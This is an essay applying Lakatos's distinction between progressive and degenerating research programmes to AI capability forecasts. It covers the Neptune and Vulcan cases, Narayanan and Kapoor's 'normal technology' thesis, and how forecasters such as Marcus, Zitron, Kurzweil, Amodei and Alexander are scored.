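# Telling progressive from degenerating programmes in rival forecasts of AI capability

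## What Lakatos proposed and how it bears on AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI capability are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. New models appear every few months, so forecasters revise their claims often. Philosophers of science have long asked how to tell whether a change improves a theory or merely saves it from a failure, and the same question applies to these revisions. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, gave an influential answer. He judged a whole series of theories by whether the changes led to new predictions, and whether some of those predictions came true.

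Reports emerged in late 2024 that training larger models on more text was bringing smaller gains. Many people who expected rapid progress then said the next gains would come from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from letting models compute for longer before answering. At about the same time, OpenAI's o3 model scored around 80% on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test that the AI researcher François Chollet had built to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Chollet and his colleagues followed it with a harder test in early 2025.

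An opponent can call either revision an excuse, and a supporter can call either one learning from evidence. The bare facts fit both descriptions.

### Why a failed prediction does not refute a central claim

Karl Popper, the philosopher whose work Lakatos started from, held that supporters of a scientific theory should specify in advance an observation that would refute it. This is close to the obvious rule that we should drop a claim once a prediction made from it fails.

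The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the problem with this rule before Popper. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, early in the twentieth century, he pointed out that physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. Newton's idea that light consists of tiny projectiles, for instance, implies that light travels faster in water than in air only when combined with several assumptions about how water and air act on the projectiles. Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, seems to have thought that such a result would conclusively refute the projectile idea. Duhem argued that it showed only an error somewhere in Newton's system, and that physicists committed enough to the projectile idea could have kept it and changed the other assumptions.

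The logic is short. Write H for the central claim, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation:

- If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore H and A₁ and … and Aₙ are not all true.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show which item on the list is false. Logic permits scientists to respond by changing either the central claim or an auxiliary assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains.

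AI forecasts depend on many assumptions. Suppose a forecaster believes that more computation reliably produces more capable models, and predicts a certain score on a certain test by the end of a certain year. The prediction also depends on assumptions about how many chips companies will buy, how fast algorithms will improve, whether usable data will run out and whether the test measures the ability in question. If no model reaches the score in time, the forecaster can blame any of these assumptions. A skeptic who predicts that neural networks alone will never pass some test of reasoning can defend that belief just as easily when a model passes. The skeptic can say that the questions had leaked into the training data, that the test never required reasoning, or that the system contained some component other than a neural network. Some explanations of this sort will be true, so a rule against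 all of them would reject good science along with the excuses.

### Hard core, protective belt and the two kinds of progress

Lakatos accepted that supporters can always save a central claim, and asked which ways of saving it deserve respect. He answered in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), which he edited with Musgrave.

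Lakatos argued that we should judge a research programme, which is a series of theories that share fixed central claims while their other assumptions change. The fixed claims form the *hard core*, which in Newton's programme consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Newtonians decided to treat these laws as irrefutable, though nobody had proved them. A *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, such as how many planets there are, how heavy they are, and how the atmosphere bends the light that reaches a telescope. When a prediction fails, supporters adjust the belt.

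The *negative heuristic* of a programme is the rule against blaming the hard core. Its *positive heuristic* is a plan, only partly spelled out, for developing the belt. Lakatos's example is Newton, who began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed, point-like sun. His own third law ruled that model out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave them size, set them spinning and let them pull on one another. Newton wasn't responding to failed observations when he made the early changes. He must have known that his first versions were false, and he knew roughly what would replace them. Similarly, a forecaster who says beforehand which parts of a model are provisional, and how new data will change them, has a much better defence than one who discovers the weak part after a miss.

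Lakatos then set two conditions for progress. A series of theories is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory keeps the unrefuted content of its predecessor and also predicts some new fact that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. The series is *empirically progressive* if some of these extra predictions come true. Anyone can check the theoretical condition at once by working out what the new theory implies, but the empirical condition may take an indefinite time to check. Lakatos called a series progressive only if it met both conditions, and degenerating if it did not. By this standard, a single revision is degenerating if it only absorbs a known failure and predicts nothing new that comes true.

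Lakatos (1973) used Marxism as his example of degeneration in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a BBC radio talk. He said Marxists had predicted the absolute impoverishment of the working class and a first socialist revolution in the most industrially developed society. When neither happened, he said, they explained both failures with assumptions "cooked up after the event". His reading of Marxism is open to dispute, but the example still shows what he meant by degeneration.

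The standard is lenient in practice. Every step has to add testable content, but in his 1970 essay Lakatos required confirmation only "every now and then". New programmes may need decades to make a successful prediction, and Lakatos thought it honest to keep working in a degenerating one so long as its supporters keep the record public. Because a degenerating programme can recover, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his verdicts as matters of degree that can change over time, describing how well a programme is doing now and how good its prospects look.

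He also argued that an experiment alone cannot refute a theory. In his view, a test compares at least two rival theories against the evidence, and a theory is refuted when a rival explains its successes and makes further predictions that are confirmed.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Lakatos made up a story to show how far a supporter of a theory can go. A small planet strays from the path that a Newtonian physicist has calculated. The physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling it off course, and astronomers build a larger telescope to look for it. When they find nothing, the physicist proposes that a cloud of dust hides the planet. When a satellite fails to detect the cloud, he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Lakatos gives the story two endings, though the physicist behaves identically in both. Early in the essay, the searches all fail and everyone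 forgets the affair. Some thirty pages later, Lakatos cites the story as an example of progress, and each prediction "is in the end verified".

Astronomy has a real pair of cases that is nearly as close. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and within a few decades astronomers could see that it was not following its calculated path. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the explanations proposed: the older observations might be bad, a comet might have struck the planet, some medium might be slowing it down, it might have a massive moon, or there might be another planet beyond it. Each of these would change the protective belt. Another suggestion, that gravity follows a different law at great distances, would change the hard core.

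The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law. In 1846 he used the differences between Uranus's predicted and observed paths to calculate the position of an unseen planet. At the end of August he published a refined position and said that a good telescope would show the planet as a disc. On the night of 23 September, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched from Berlin and found an object that was missing from their star chart, less than one degree from the predicted position. By the next night it had moved, which confirmed that it was not a star.

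Le Verrier's prediction was only partly right. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019), he put Neptune's average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, when the true figure is about 30, and he made the planet roughly twice as heavy as it is. But he was right about where in the sky to look, which was all that observers needed.

Le Verrier also worked on Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts forward with each orbit, and it was shifting faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. The excess is 43 arcseconds, or about 0.012 degrees, per century. In 1859 he proposed the same kind of remedy, a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which astronomers named Vulcan. Batygin and colleagues calculate that a planet of about three Earth masses, circling the Sun about every three days, would produce the excess.

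Observers reported seeing Vulcan many times in the following decades. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) recounts that expeditions to the solar eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 went partly to look for it. But nobody ever produced credible evidence that it existed, and Einstein's general theory of relativity then accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

In 1859 nobody could have told the Neptune and Vulcan proposals apart by their form. In both, the same astronomer kept the same hard core and changed the belt by adding one planet, which observers could look for. If anything, there was more reason to trust the Vulcan proposal, because the method had just worked for Neptune. Both proposals were testable, so both met the theoretical condition, but only Neptune met the empirical one. Vulcan was a reasonable proposal that turned out to be false. Anyone dismissing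 it as ad hoc would first have to say which of the phrase's several senses they meant.

The failed searches did not end Newton's programme either. For decades astronomers counted Mercury's motion among its many unsolved problems, and in Lakatos's view it became a refutation only in hindsight, once Einstein had explained it better. Many philosophers count this explanation in favour of Einstein's theory, even though Mercury's motion was already well known, because he did not use that fact to build the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) discusses this property under the name use-novelty.

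An apparently successful prediction can also mislead. Percival Lowell inferred a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses from remaining irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto near the expected place. But Pluto was there by coincidence. It has roughly 1/3,200 of the mass that Lowell's planet needed, and Batygin and colleagues report that the irregularities vanished when astronomers corrected their figure for Neptune's mass by 0.5%.

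### The two camps and their yardsticks

People usually divide the debate about AI progress into two camps, each of which contains several research programmes in Lakatos's sense, with different hard cores. The bullish camp expects that extending current methods will soon lead to very high capability, and the skeptical camp doubts it.

On the bullish side, supporters of the scaling thesis hold that models keep improving as developers add computation and data. The biological anchors forecast of 2020 estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes, with dates, how AI systems take over AI research. Among the skeptics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic rules, code or search, while Chollet designs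 puzzles to test for intelligence as he defines it. A missed date in *AI 2027* does not by itself count against the scaling thesis, and a model could master Chollet's puzzles without showing whether Marcus is right.

In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 applies Lakatos to this debate and judges Chollet's series of tests progressive, likening it to the search for Neptune because each test sets out in advance what would count as success. The comparison is incomplete because Le Verrier told astronomers what they would find, while a new test that current models fail shows only that those models have a weakness now. The test supports a theory of intelligence only once somebody uses the theory to predict which systems will pass.

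Three measures come up again and again in these arguments:

- A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems with one another and often with humans.
- A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate such as 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The system itself may finish in minutes.
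- *Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

Each of the three rests on an assumption in the protective belt: that the benchmark tasks represent the ability of interest, that the timed tasks resemble real work, or that an efficiency gain measured on small models carries over to large ones. Either camp can, and sometimes should, revise these assumptions after a surprise.

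### The order of the judgement

Neptune and Vulcan looked alike until the observers reported back, so judging a revision takes more than a look at its form. The work goes in order, with the same questions for both camps:

1. State what the programme's supporters hold fixed and what they allow themselves to revise, preferably from what they wrote before the surprise.
2. Establish what they predicted, in what words and for what date, and whether it came true.
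3. Ask whether the revision has independent support or new testable consequences. If it has neither, it is ad hoc.
4. For each success, decide whether it counts as a new prediction or whether the forecaster had already used the evidence to build the forecast.
5. Weigh the success by how probable the rival camp thought it. A result that both camps expected cannot separate them.
6. Only then decide whether to stay with the programme or abandon it, which is where the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard, having no time limit, never tells anyone to stop.

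## Stating what a camp holds fixed and what it may revise

We can't tell whether a revision changed a programme's hard core unless we know what the core was. AI forecasters publish essays, talks and interviews, but they seldom say which claim they will keep whatever happens. Somebody has to reconstruct the programme from that record, preferably before checking how the predictions turned out.

### Writing the programme down

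A record of what a camp holds fixed and what it may revise starts with dated statements in the supporters' own words, oldest first. Dates matter because people restate their views after a surprise, and the new version tends to sound like what they meant all along. Where two versions differ, the record includes both.

An analyst can then sort the claims, placing those that supporters have repeated unchanged through several surprises in the core and those they have altered in the belt. How supporters responded to surprises is better evidence than which claims they call central. A claim that nothing has yet threatened stays unsorted.

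Finally, a judge can look for a result that supporters say would change their minds. Few people offer one, but *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on why AI agents need environments where software can reliably check their work, lists several. One is agents completing more than 90% of long workflows in environments below the required standard. Another is smooth improvement where the paper predicts a sharp threshold. When supporters name no such result, a judge can derive one from their predictions, but should label it as derived.

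An opponent's summary of a view is a poor substitute for its supporters' own words. *Grounded Scaling* describes a rival view, "AI as normal technology", as predicting that agents' success will rise gradually. Its supporters allow for sudden improvements in AI methods and deny only that these quickly produce economic change. A sudden jump in agents' scores would therefore refute the summary but not the view its supporters hold.

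### Whose programme it is

A programme can belong to one person, a research group or a larger set of people, but a whole camp is usually too big to share one. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the skeptics as an eclectic group united by disbelief that AI will live up to high expectations. People can share that disbelief for entirely different reasons. Suppose one skeptic says in 2024 that language models are about to stop improving, and another says in 2026 that better models change the economy only slowly. If we treat them as one speaker, they seem to have retreated from the first claim to the second, though neither has changed their view. Anyone who compares one bullish forecaster's date of 2027 with another's of 2035 and calls the difference a delay makes the same mistake.

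Dividing people into too many camps hides retreats. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the debate about AI risk into 143 mechanisms, or chains of reasoning, and counts the speakers behind each. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and two argued that physical and infrastructural constraints prevent a fast AI takeover. This method works well for mapping a debate but poorly for judging revisions. A speaker who drops the first argument after a surprise and takes up the second has retreated, yet both arguments stay on the map unchanged. We also miss a retreat if we treat each of an author's essays as a separate position, or if a group's boldest member makes the prediction and its most cautious member explains why it failed.

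The best unit to assess is the smallest set of people who share a core and endorse the same predictions. Regular co-authors usually qualify. An assessor should choose the unit before looking at the results, and check that anyone who would have taken credit for a success is also held responsible for a failure.

### Whether a forecast can be a programme

One could object that Lakatos wrote about scientific theories, and a forecast isn't a theory. "Human-level AI by 2035" doesn't explain anything in the way that Newton's laws explain how bodies move. Fisher and Severini give this objection some support by concluding that the prominent debates about AI's future are subjective, philosophical disagreements about technological change more than objective ones about the technology.

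The objection is right about forecasts that give only a date. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defines by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters there gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. That number combines many people's judgments without their reasons. If the forecasters later move the date, nobody can call the move progressive or degenerating, because there is no stated assumption to inspect. Scoring such forecasts for accuracy over many questions is still worthwhile, but it is a different exercise.

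Other forecasts rest on a stated mechanism, and the method can judge them. Disagreements about how technologies change societies are disagreements between theories, even if rough ones, and economic history provides evidence about them. A mechanism implies more than the headline date. It also limits the excuses available after a miss, because each excuse changes an assumption that affects the forecast's other implications.

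Extrapolating a trend falls somewhere in between. It commits the forecaster to every value along the way, so observers can catch an error early. But if the forecaster has never said what keeps the trend going, a departure from it gives no reason to prefer one revision to another.

Even with a mechanism, Lakatos's account fits AI forecasting only loosely. AI has only one history, and nobody can rerun it with slower chips. Forecasters also give advice, which can change the outcome they are forecasting.

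### "AI as Normal Technology" in 2025

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make a good test case, because they state a mechanism and have kept explaining it in print. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, expect its capabilities to keep growing, and don't consider themselves AI skeptics. They are in the skeptical camp only because they reject the idea that superintelligence is imminent.

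Their core has two parts. The first is that capability is distinct from impact, because benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when a laboratory develops it. The second is that diffusion is slow. After someone invents a method, companies have to build products, users change their habits and organisations restructure, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Their main evidence is historical. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics, and the gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines.

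In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their core as the causal framework, without any of the specific impacts. They call it "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. It is too weak to test on its own, because a causal chain can have many links and still run quickly. The core therefore has to include the slow timescale too. The record supports this, since they stated that timescale in April 2025 and Narayanan was still talking of decades in July 2026.

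The claims in the belt explain where the delay comes from. Agents are less reliable than their best performances suggest, and much of what an organisation knows is unwritten. Safety concerns limit how fast developers can learn from real-world mistakes, which is partly why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Benchmarks overstate usefulness, so GPT-4's reported top-10% score on the bar exam is weak evidence of its ability to practise law. If any one of these claims failed, the others would still support the conclusion, which makes the core sturdy but also hard to test.

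Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities, but they did make predictions:

- Economic impacts will be gradual, with no sudden automation of a vast part of the economy (April 2025).
- A growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying its tasks (April 2025).
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest (April 2025).
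- The world in 2027 will look much like the world in 2025 (September 2025).

A footnote to the guide says the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems automate the research that improves them.

The rival view is that capable enough systems will remove the delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that such systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. The two sides therefore disagree about something observable, whether more capable AI shortens the later stages. But each has discounted much of the present evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, and by the same reasoning they declined the support of readers won over by the disappointing GPT-5. Proponents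 of rapid diffusion hold that today's productivity figures are uninformative about an economy with far more capable AI. Both exclusions follow from the stated mechanisms, so neither is an evasion in itself, but together they leave few results that both sides would accept as a test today.

### What the authors said in 2026

Software engineering was a difficult case for a theory of slow diffusion, because it has few regulatory barriers and programmers adopted coding agents quickly. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had completely rejected the claim that people were adopting AI at unprecedented speed. In June 2026 they published *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, which describes adoption in this one profession as "exceptionally rapid".

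Because adoption now accounted for less of the delay, they attributed it to the job itself. In their model, engineers decide what to build, build it, and deliver something they can answer for. AI shortens the second step and leaves the other two largely intact. They cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30% more releases. They also cite Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. They drew a new prediction from the model, that even instant and perfect code-writing would change little and the mass layoffs others forecast won't come.

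This is a change in the belt. It builds on the 2025 essay, which had already predicted more human work in specifying tasks and controlling AI, and it rules out something that could well happen. But Narayanan and Kapoor add that society can choose, through law and shared norms, to keep humans accountable. If companies did replace their engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor could then describe the result as a bad choice rather than a failed prediction, so it is best to record the prediction about layoffs separately from the advice.

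Narayanan (2026) touched on mathematics in *What will be left for us to work on?*, the published version of his July keynote to a machine learning conference. He argued that AI is much better at tasks with verifiable results, and that creativity is the opposite kind of task. To him, language models seemed "nowhere close" to great moments of scientific insight, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow domains such as the Erdős problems, a collection of open questions in mathematics. He presented these ideas as hypotheses.

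By late November there were AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and of a Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, a 2026 explainer in the Hindustan Times, reports that both proofs depend on software checks and that one proof's own author does not yet fully understand it. Since software can check a proof, Narayanan could count these results among the verifiable tasks where he expected progress. But it is hard to call them narrow, and he now needs to revise his claim about insight or define the term more sharply. The core doesn't depend on that claim, because diffusion could be slow however inventive the models are. He had also predicted that new tools and specialised roles would emerge to help people understand AI solutions, which can now be tested in mathematics.

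On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They restated the core claim that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than capability does. They kept the distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks, and reported that expert reviewers had rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced for them.

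The wording on self-improvement changed most. In April 2025 the argument applied even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. Taken alone, the new wording is weaker, because rapid economic change caused by self-improvement would refute the 2025 version but fall outside the 2026 one. A fair record also has to include Narayanan's later argument in the keynote that no laboratory milestone, including self-improvement, would suddenly put everyone out of work, since it restores much of the earlier claim.

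It also needs a definition. Narayanan pointed out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean anything from automated tuning to replacing the whole worldwide community of AI researchers, and the evidence differs accordingly:

- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could independently find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human-made gain.
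- Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, set 45 AI research tasks and measured how far agents got from a working baseline to the best possible score. The strongest model closed 29.7% of the gap on average.
- Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved in one year by what would earlier have taken two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI help with coding.

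Narayanan and Kapoor have not said whether their condition requires AI to do the research alone, which has not happened, or only a large speed-up, which may already have happened.

The prediction about forecasting has a similar gap. In 2025 the human side meant trained people, especially teams with "simple automated tools". The guide added that advances in AI could improve both sides of the comparison, and by July 2026 Narayanan was describing a race between AI acting alone and AI-assisted humans. The 2025 essay had also made that broader comparison, but AI would find it much harder to win. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI now beats the best human forecasters, citing people who report large profits from using it on prediction markets. Those profits can't settle the question until someone decides which humans the AI has to beat and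 whether they may use the same AI.

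## Establishing what was predicted and whether it came true

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not beat trained humans at forecasting, but did not specify which trained humans. Most published forecasts leave something unspecified. After the event, supporters and critics can each choose the interpretation that favours their side. So we need to establish what a forecast claimed and whether it failed before asking whether a revision rescues it.

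### What to write down

A complete record of a forecast includes its exact wording, the date it was made, a deadline, a probability and the measure that will be used to judge whether it came true, but few forecasts come with all five.

The record of a forecast should include any conditions, because people drop them when they retell it. A Reddit user's list of failed predictions by Ed Zitron, a widely cited AI skeptic, included one that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. The blogger Dan Luu checked the original post in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) and found that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which it did raise.

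A prediction's date shows what the forecaster could have known. In his *Review of past predictions*, from the start of 2025, Marcus stood by three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced its o3 model. If he had made them an hour later, they would have been a reaction to o3.

If a forecast has no deadline, its defenders can always say that the forecaster is early rather than wrong, as some of Zitron's defenders do. By contrast, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu's 2022 review of futurists found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. Because both predictions have dates, we can say that the first one failed and that the deadline moved from 2011 to 2029 in 15 years.

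A miss should count more against a forecaster the higher the probability they gave. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, during 2025. None did, and Jessica Taylor marked the forecast false in *2025 in AI predictions*. But four in ten of a good forecaster's 60% predictions should fail. The Brier score accounts for this by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. McLau's forecast scores 0.36, while a 99% forecast would have scored 0.98.

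A label such as "high confidence" is a poor substitute for a probability. Marcus applied that label to seventeen of his predictions for 2025. He should have expected about one miss if he meant 95%, but three or four if he meant 80%.

Forecasters most often leave out the measure by which a prediction should be judged. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", citing an outside estimate that fewer people were using Facebook. Luu instead looked at Meta's accounts, where revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025 and operating profit rose from $47 billion to $83 billion. Revenue and profit are much better measures of a company's health than that estimate, but Zitron had not named them or set a date, so a determined supporter can still say that Meta will fail later.

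Even when the measure is clear, someone has to judge whether a prediction came true. According to Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, in 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a 97% chance that a significantly better deep-learning language model would appear before 2030, "by Gary Marcus' admission". Making Marcus the judge keeps Alexander from grading himself generously, but it also makes the forecast partly about what Marcus will be willing to say.

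### Why scorecards disagree

People often cite a forecaster's overall hit rate instead of looking at the individual claims. Kurzweil's is 86%, 42%, 30% or 7%, depending on who counted. The 86% is his own figure. The 7% is Luu's, for a list on Wikipedia that a popular article had cited to support the 86%. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the other two, which come from two groups of volunteers who graded predictions in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

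Two recent scorecards are larger or more systematic. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the developer davegoldblatt (2026) used language models to score 2,218 claims from Marcus's blog against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. The verdicts are in a GitHub repository, marcus-claims-dataset. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, includes the results of its own forecasts since 2018.

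| Forecaster and scorecard | Who graded | Which claims | Treatment of vague claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, by Marcus | The forecaster | The 17 "high confidence" items among 25 predictions for 2025 | Counted them | 16 correct |
| Marcus, by davegoldblatt | Claude, with ChatGPT as a cross-check | 2,218 claims from 474 posts | Marked many of them "supported" | More right than wrong where checkable |
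| Zitron, by Luu | Luu | A list from ChatGPT, which Luu checked against the posts | Removed unfalsifiable and tautological ones | Generally wrong |
| Kurzweil, by Kurzweil | The forecaster | 147 predictions | Counted 12 as "essentially correct" though a year or two off | 86% |
| Kurzweil, by Luu | Luu | Wikipedia's list | Did not score claims too vague to judge | 7% |
| Kurzweil, in *Assessing Kurzweil* | Two groups of volunteers | 172 predictions from one book | Offered "cannot decide", which graders chose just over 10% of the time | 42% and 30% at least weakly true |
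| State of AI Report | Its authors | Every forecast in each annual report, 69 in all | Required a checkable event and a deadline | 33 hits, 13 partials, 23 misses |

The State of AI Report has the best method for choosing which forecasts to grade. It publishes about ten a year, never edits the wording and grades all of them the following year, so it can't quietly omit a failure. Marcus also published his list in advance, and it was fair to score the "high confidence" group separately. But he didn't name the one that failed when he announced the count, and about half of the seventeen concern matters such as profits, copyright lawsuits, regulation and energy use. His 16 out of 17 is therefore a poor guide to how well he predicts what AI systems can do, even before considering how easy the predictions were.

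Choosing predictions fairly is harder when the grader assembles the list afterwards. Luu began after seeing a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record, and sensibly asked ChatGPT for predictions with no tilt towards right or wrong ones. But a chatbot may well find a writer's notorious failures more easily than forgotten successes, and nobody has checked what it missed. Collections of bullish predictions have a similar problem. The forecasts for 2025 that Taylor gathered mostly overestimated AI, but Taylor points out that people who make striking near-term predictions are the most likely to expect striking progress.

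Vague claims can raise or lower a score. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, readers who looked through the Marcus repository found "supported" beside statements such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which is a true remark about a picture, not a prediction. Many other entries describe the state of technology when Marcus wrote them, so the overall percentage mixes his forecasts with his commentary.

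Removing vague claims also takes judgement. Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse or raise money is a miss on the Reddit user's reading and a hit on a literal one. Luu left it out because OpenAI itself expected its costs to exceed its revenue, which made one of the two outcomes nearly certain. That is a good reason, but Luu already knew how the prediction turned out. A grader who wants to be trusted should decide what to exclude before looking up any results, or ask someone else to decide.

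Graders must also decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers graded this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the bold half false and the trivial half true. Marcus instead combined his three pre-o3 predictions into a single item. In the repository, 120 separate claims concern hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 63 concern an AI bubble, so scoring each claim separately could count repetitions of one correct point as many successful predictions.

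In the discussion, davegoldblatt conceded most of this. He called the overall accuracy a distraction and considered the pattern across topics more informative. The models marked 57% of the hallucination claims as supported and 41% of the bubble claims as contradicted. But he had kept no sources or reasoning for individual verdicts, and he had no good answer to the objection that language models were grading claims about language models. Another reader suggested linking claims into chains of argument, so that a true premise gets less credit when its author uses it to support a false conclusion. This would suit the debate about AI, because someone can correctly identify many flaws in today's models and still draw the wrong conclusions from them.

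A forecasting record also depends on how much credit partly correct forecasts get. The State of AI Report calls a forecast partial if it had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as size or the company involved. Its record is 48% if partials get no credit, 57% if they get half and 67% if they get full credit. The forecasts it made in 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses, so they score 20%, 45% or 70% under the same three rules. The report grades its own forecasts and advises readers to be suspicious of the partials. It publishes a justification for each verdict, which makes the partials easy to scrutinise.

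An outside grader removes one source of bias but still has to interpret unclear predictions. Marcus predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of "the work force" without saying whose. The Metaculus page *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* turned this into a question about the global workforce. The choice made no difference in 2025, but it easily could in a year when AI displaced many workers in rich countries and few elsewhere.

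### Amodei and 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described to the Council on Foreign Relations a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that AI may be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, though programmers would still have to make the design decisions.

The statement is dated and has a number and a deadline of about 10 September 2025. Its only indication of probability is "I think". Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, or whether to count lines, finished programs or hours of work. The follow-up about "essentially all" is weaker, because "may" makes it compatible with any result.

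Later readers filled the gaps differently:

- Taylor used the six-month deadline and judged the claim "False in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines is not a relevant metric.
- The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of 2025 and the scope as all software code, and also judged that the prediction had failed.
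- Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies that Anthropic works with.

The prediction was false as he stated it. He spoke of "the code" and of a world, without limiting the claim to his own company, and AI was not writing 90% of the world's code by September or by December. The narrower claim about Anthropic may well be true if we count lines, but he made it after the deadline. It should be recorded separately, as a report about one company and not as a successful forecast.

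His critics also altered the prediction. The Centre's version gave him more than three extra months, though this didn't change the result. After the fact, Taylor ruled out counting lines, although that is a natural reading of "writing 90 percent of the code". AI can produce a great many lines without doing 90% of a programmer's work. That makes the share of lines a poor measure of progress, but Amodei could still have been right about it. A judge who finds the literal claim uninteresting should say so but still grade it.

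### Alexander's bet on pictures

Alexander's 2022 bet had much better terms but still ended in dispute. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often muddled scenes with several objects, for example by giving a hat to the wrong figure. Alexander had predicted that such flaws would soon disappear. His evidence, he recalled in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, was that newer versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. A reader called Vitor doubted the prediction, and in June they bet $100.

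They agreed on five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would produce ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the pictures was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would judge.

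In September 2022 Alexander announced victory in a post called "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months". He had obtained pictures from Google's Imagen, which would not draw people at the time, so the prompts used robots instead of humans. Readers objected to the substitution, and many also thought the pictures got details wrong. The data-labelling company Surge AI asked its professional raters, who agreed with the objectors. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly, and he again announced that he had won.

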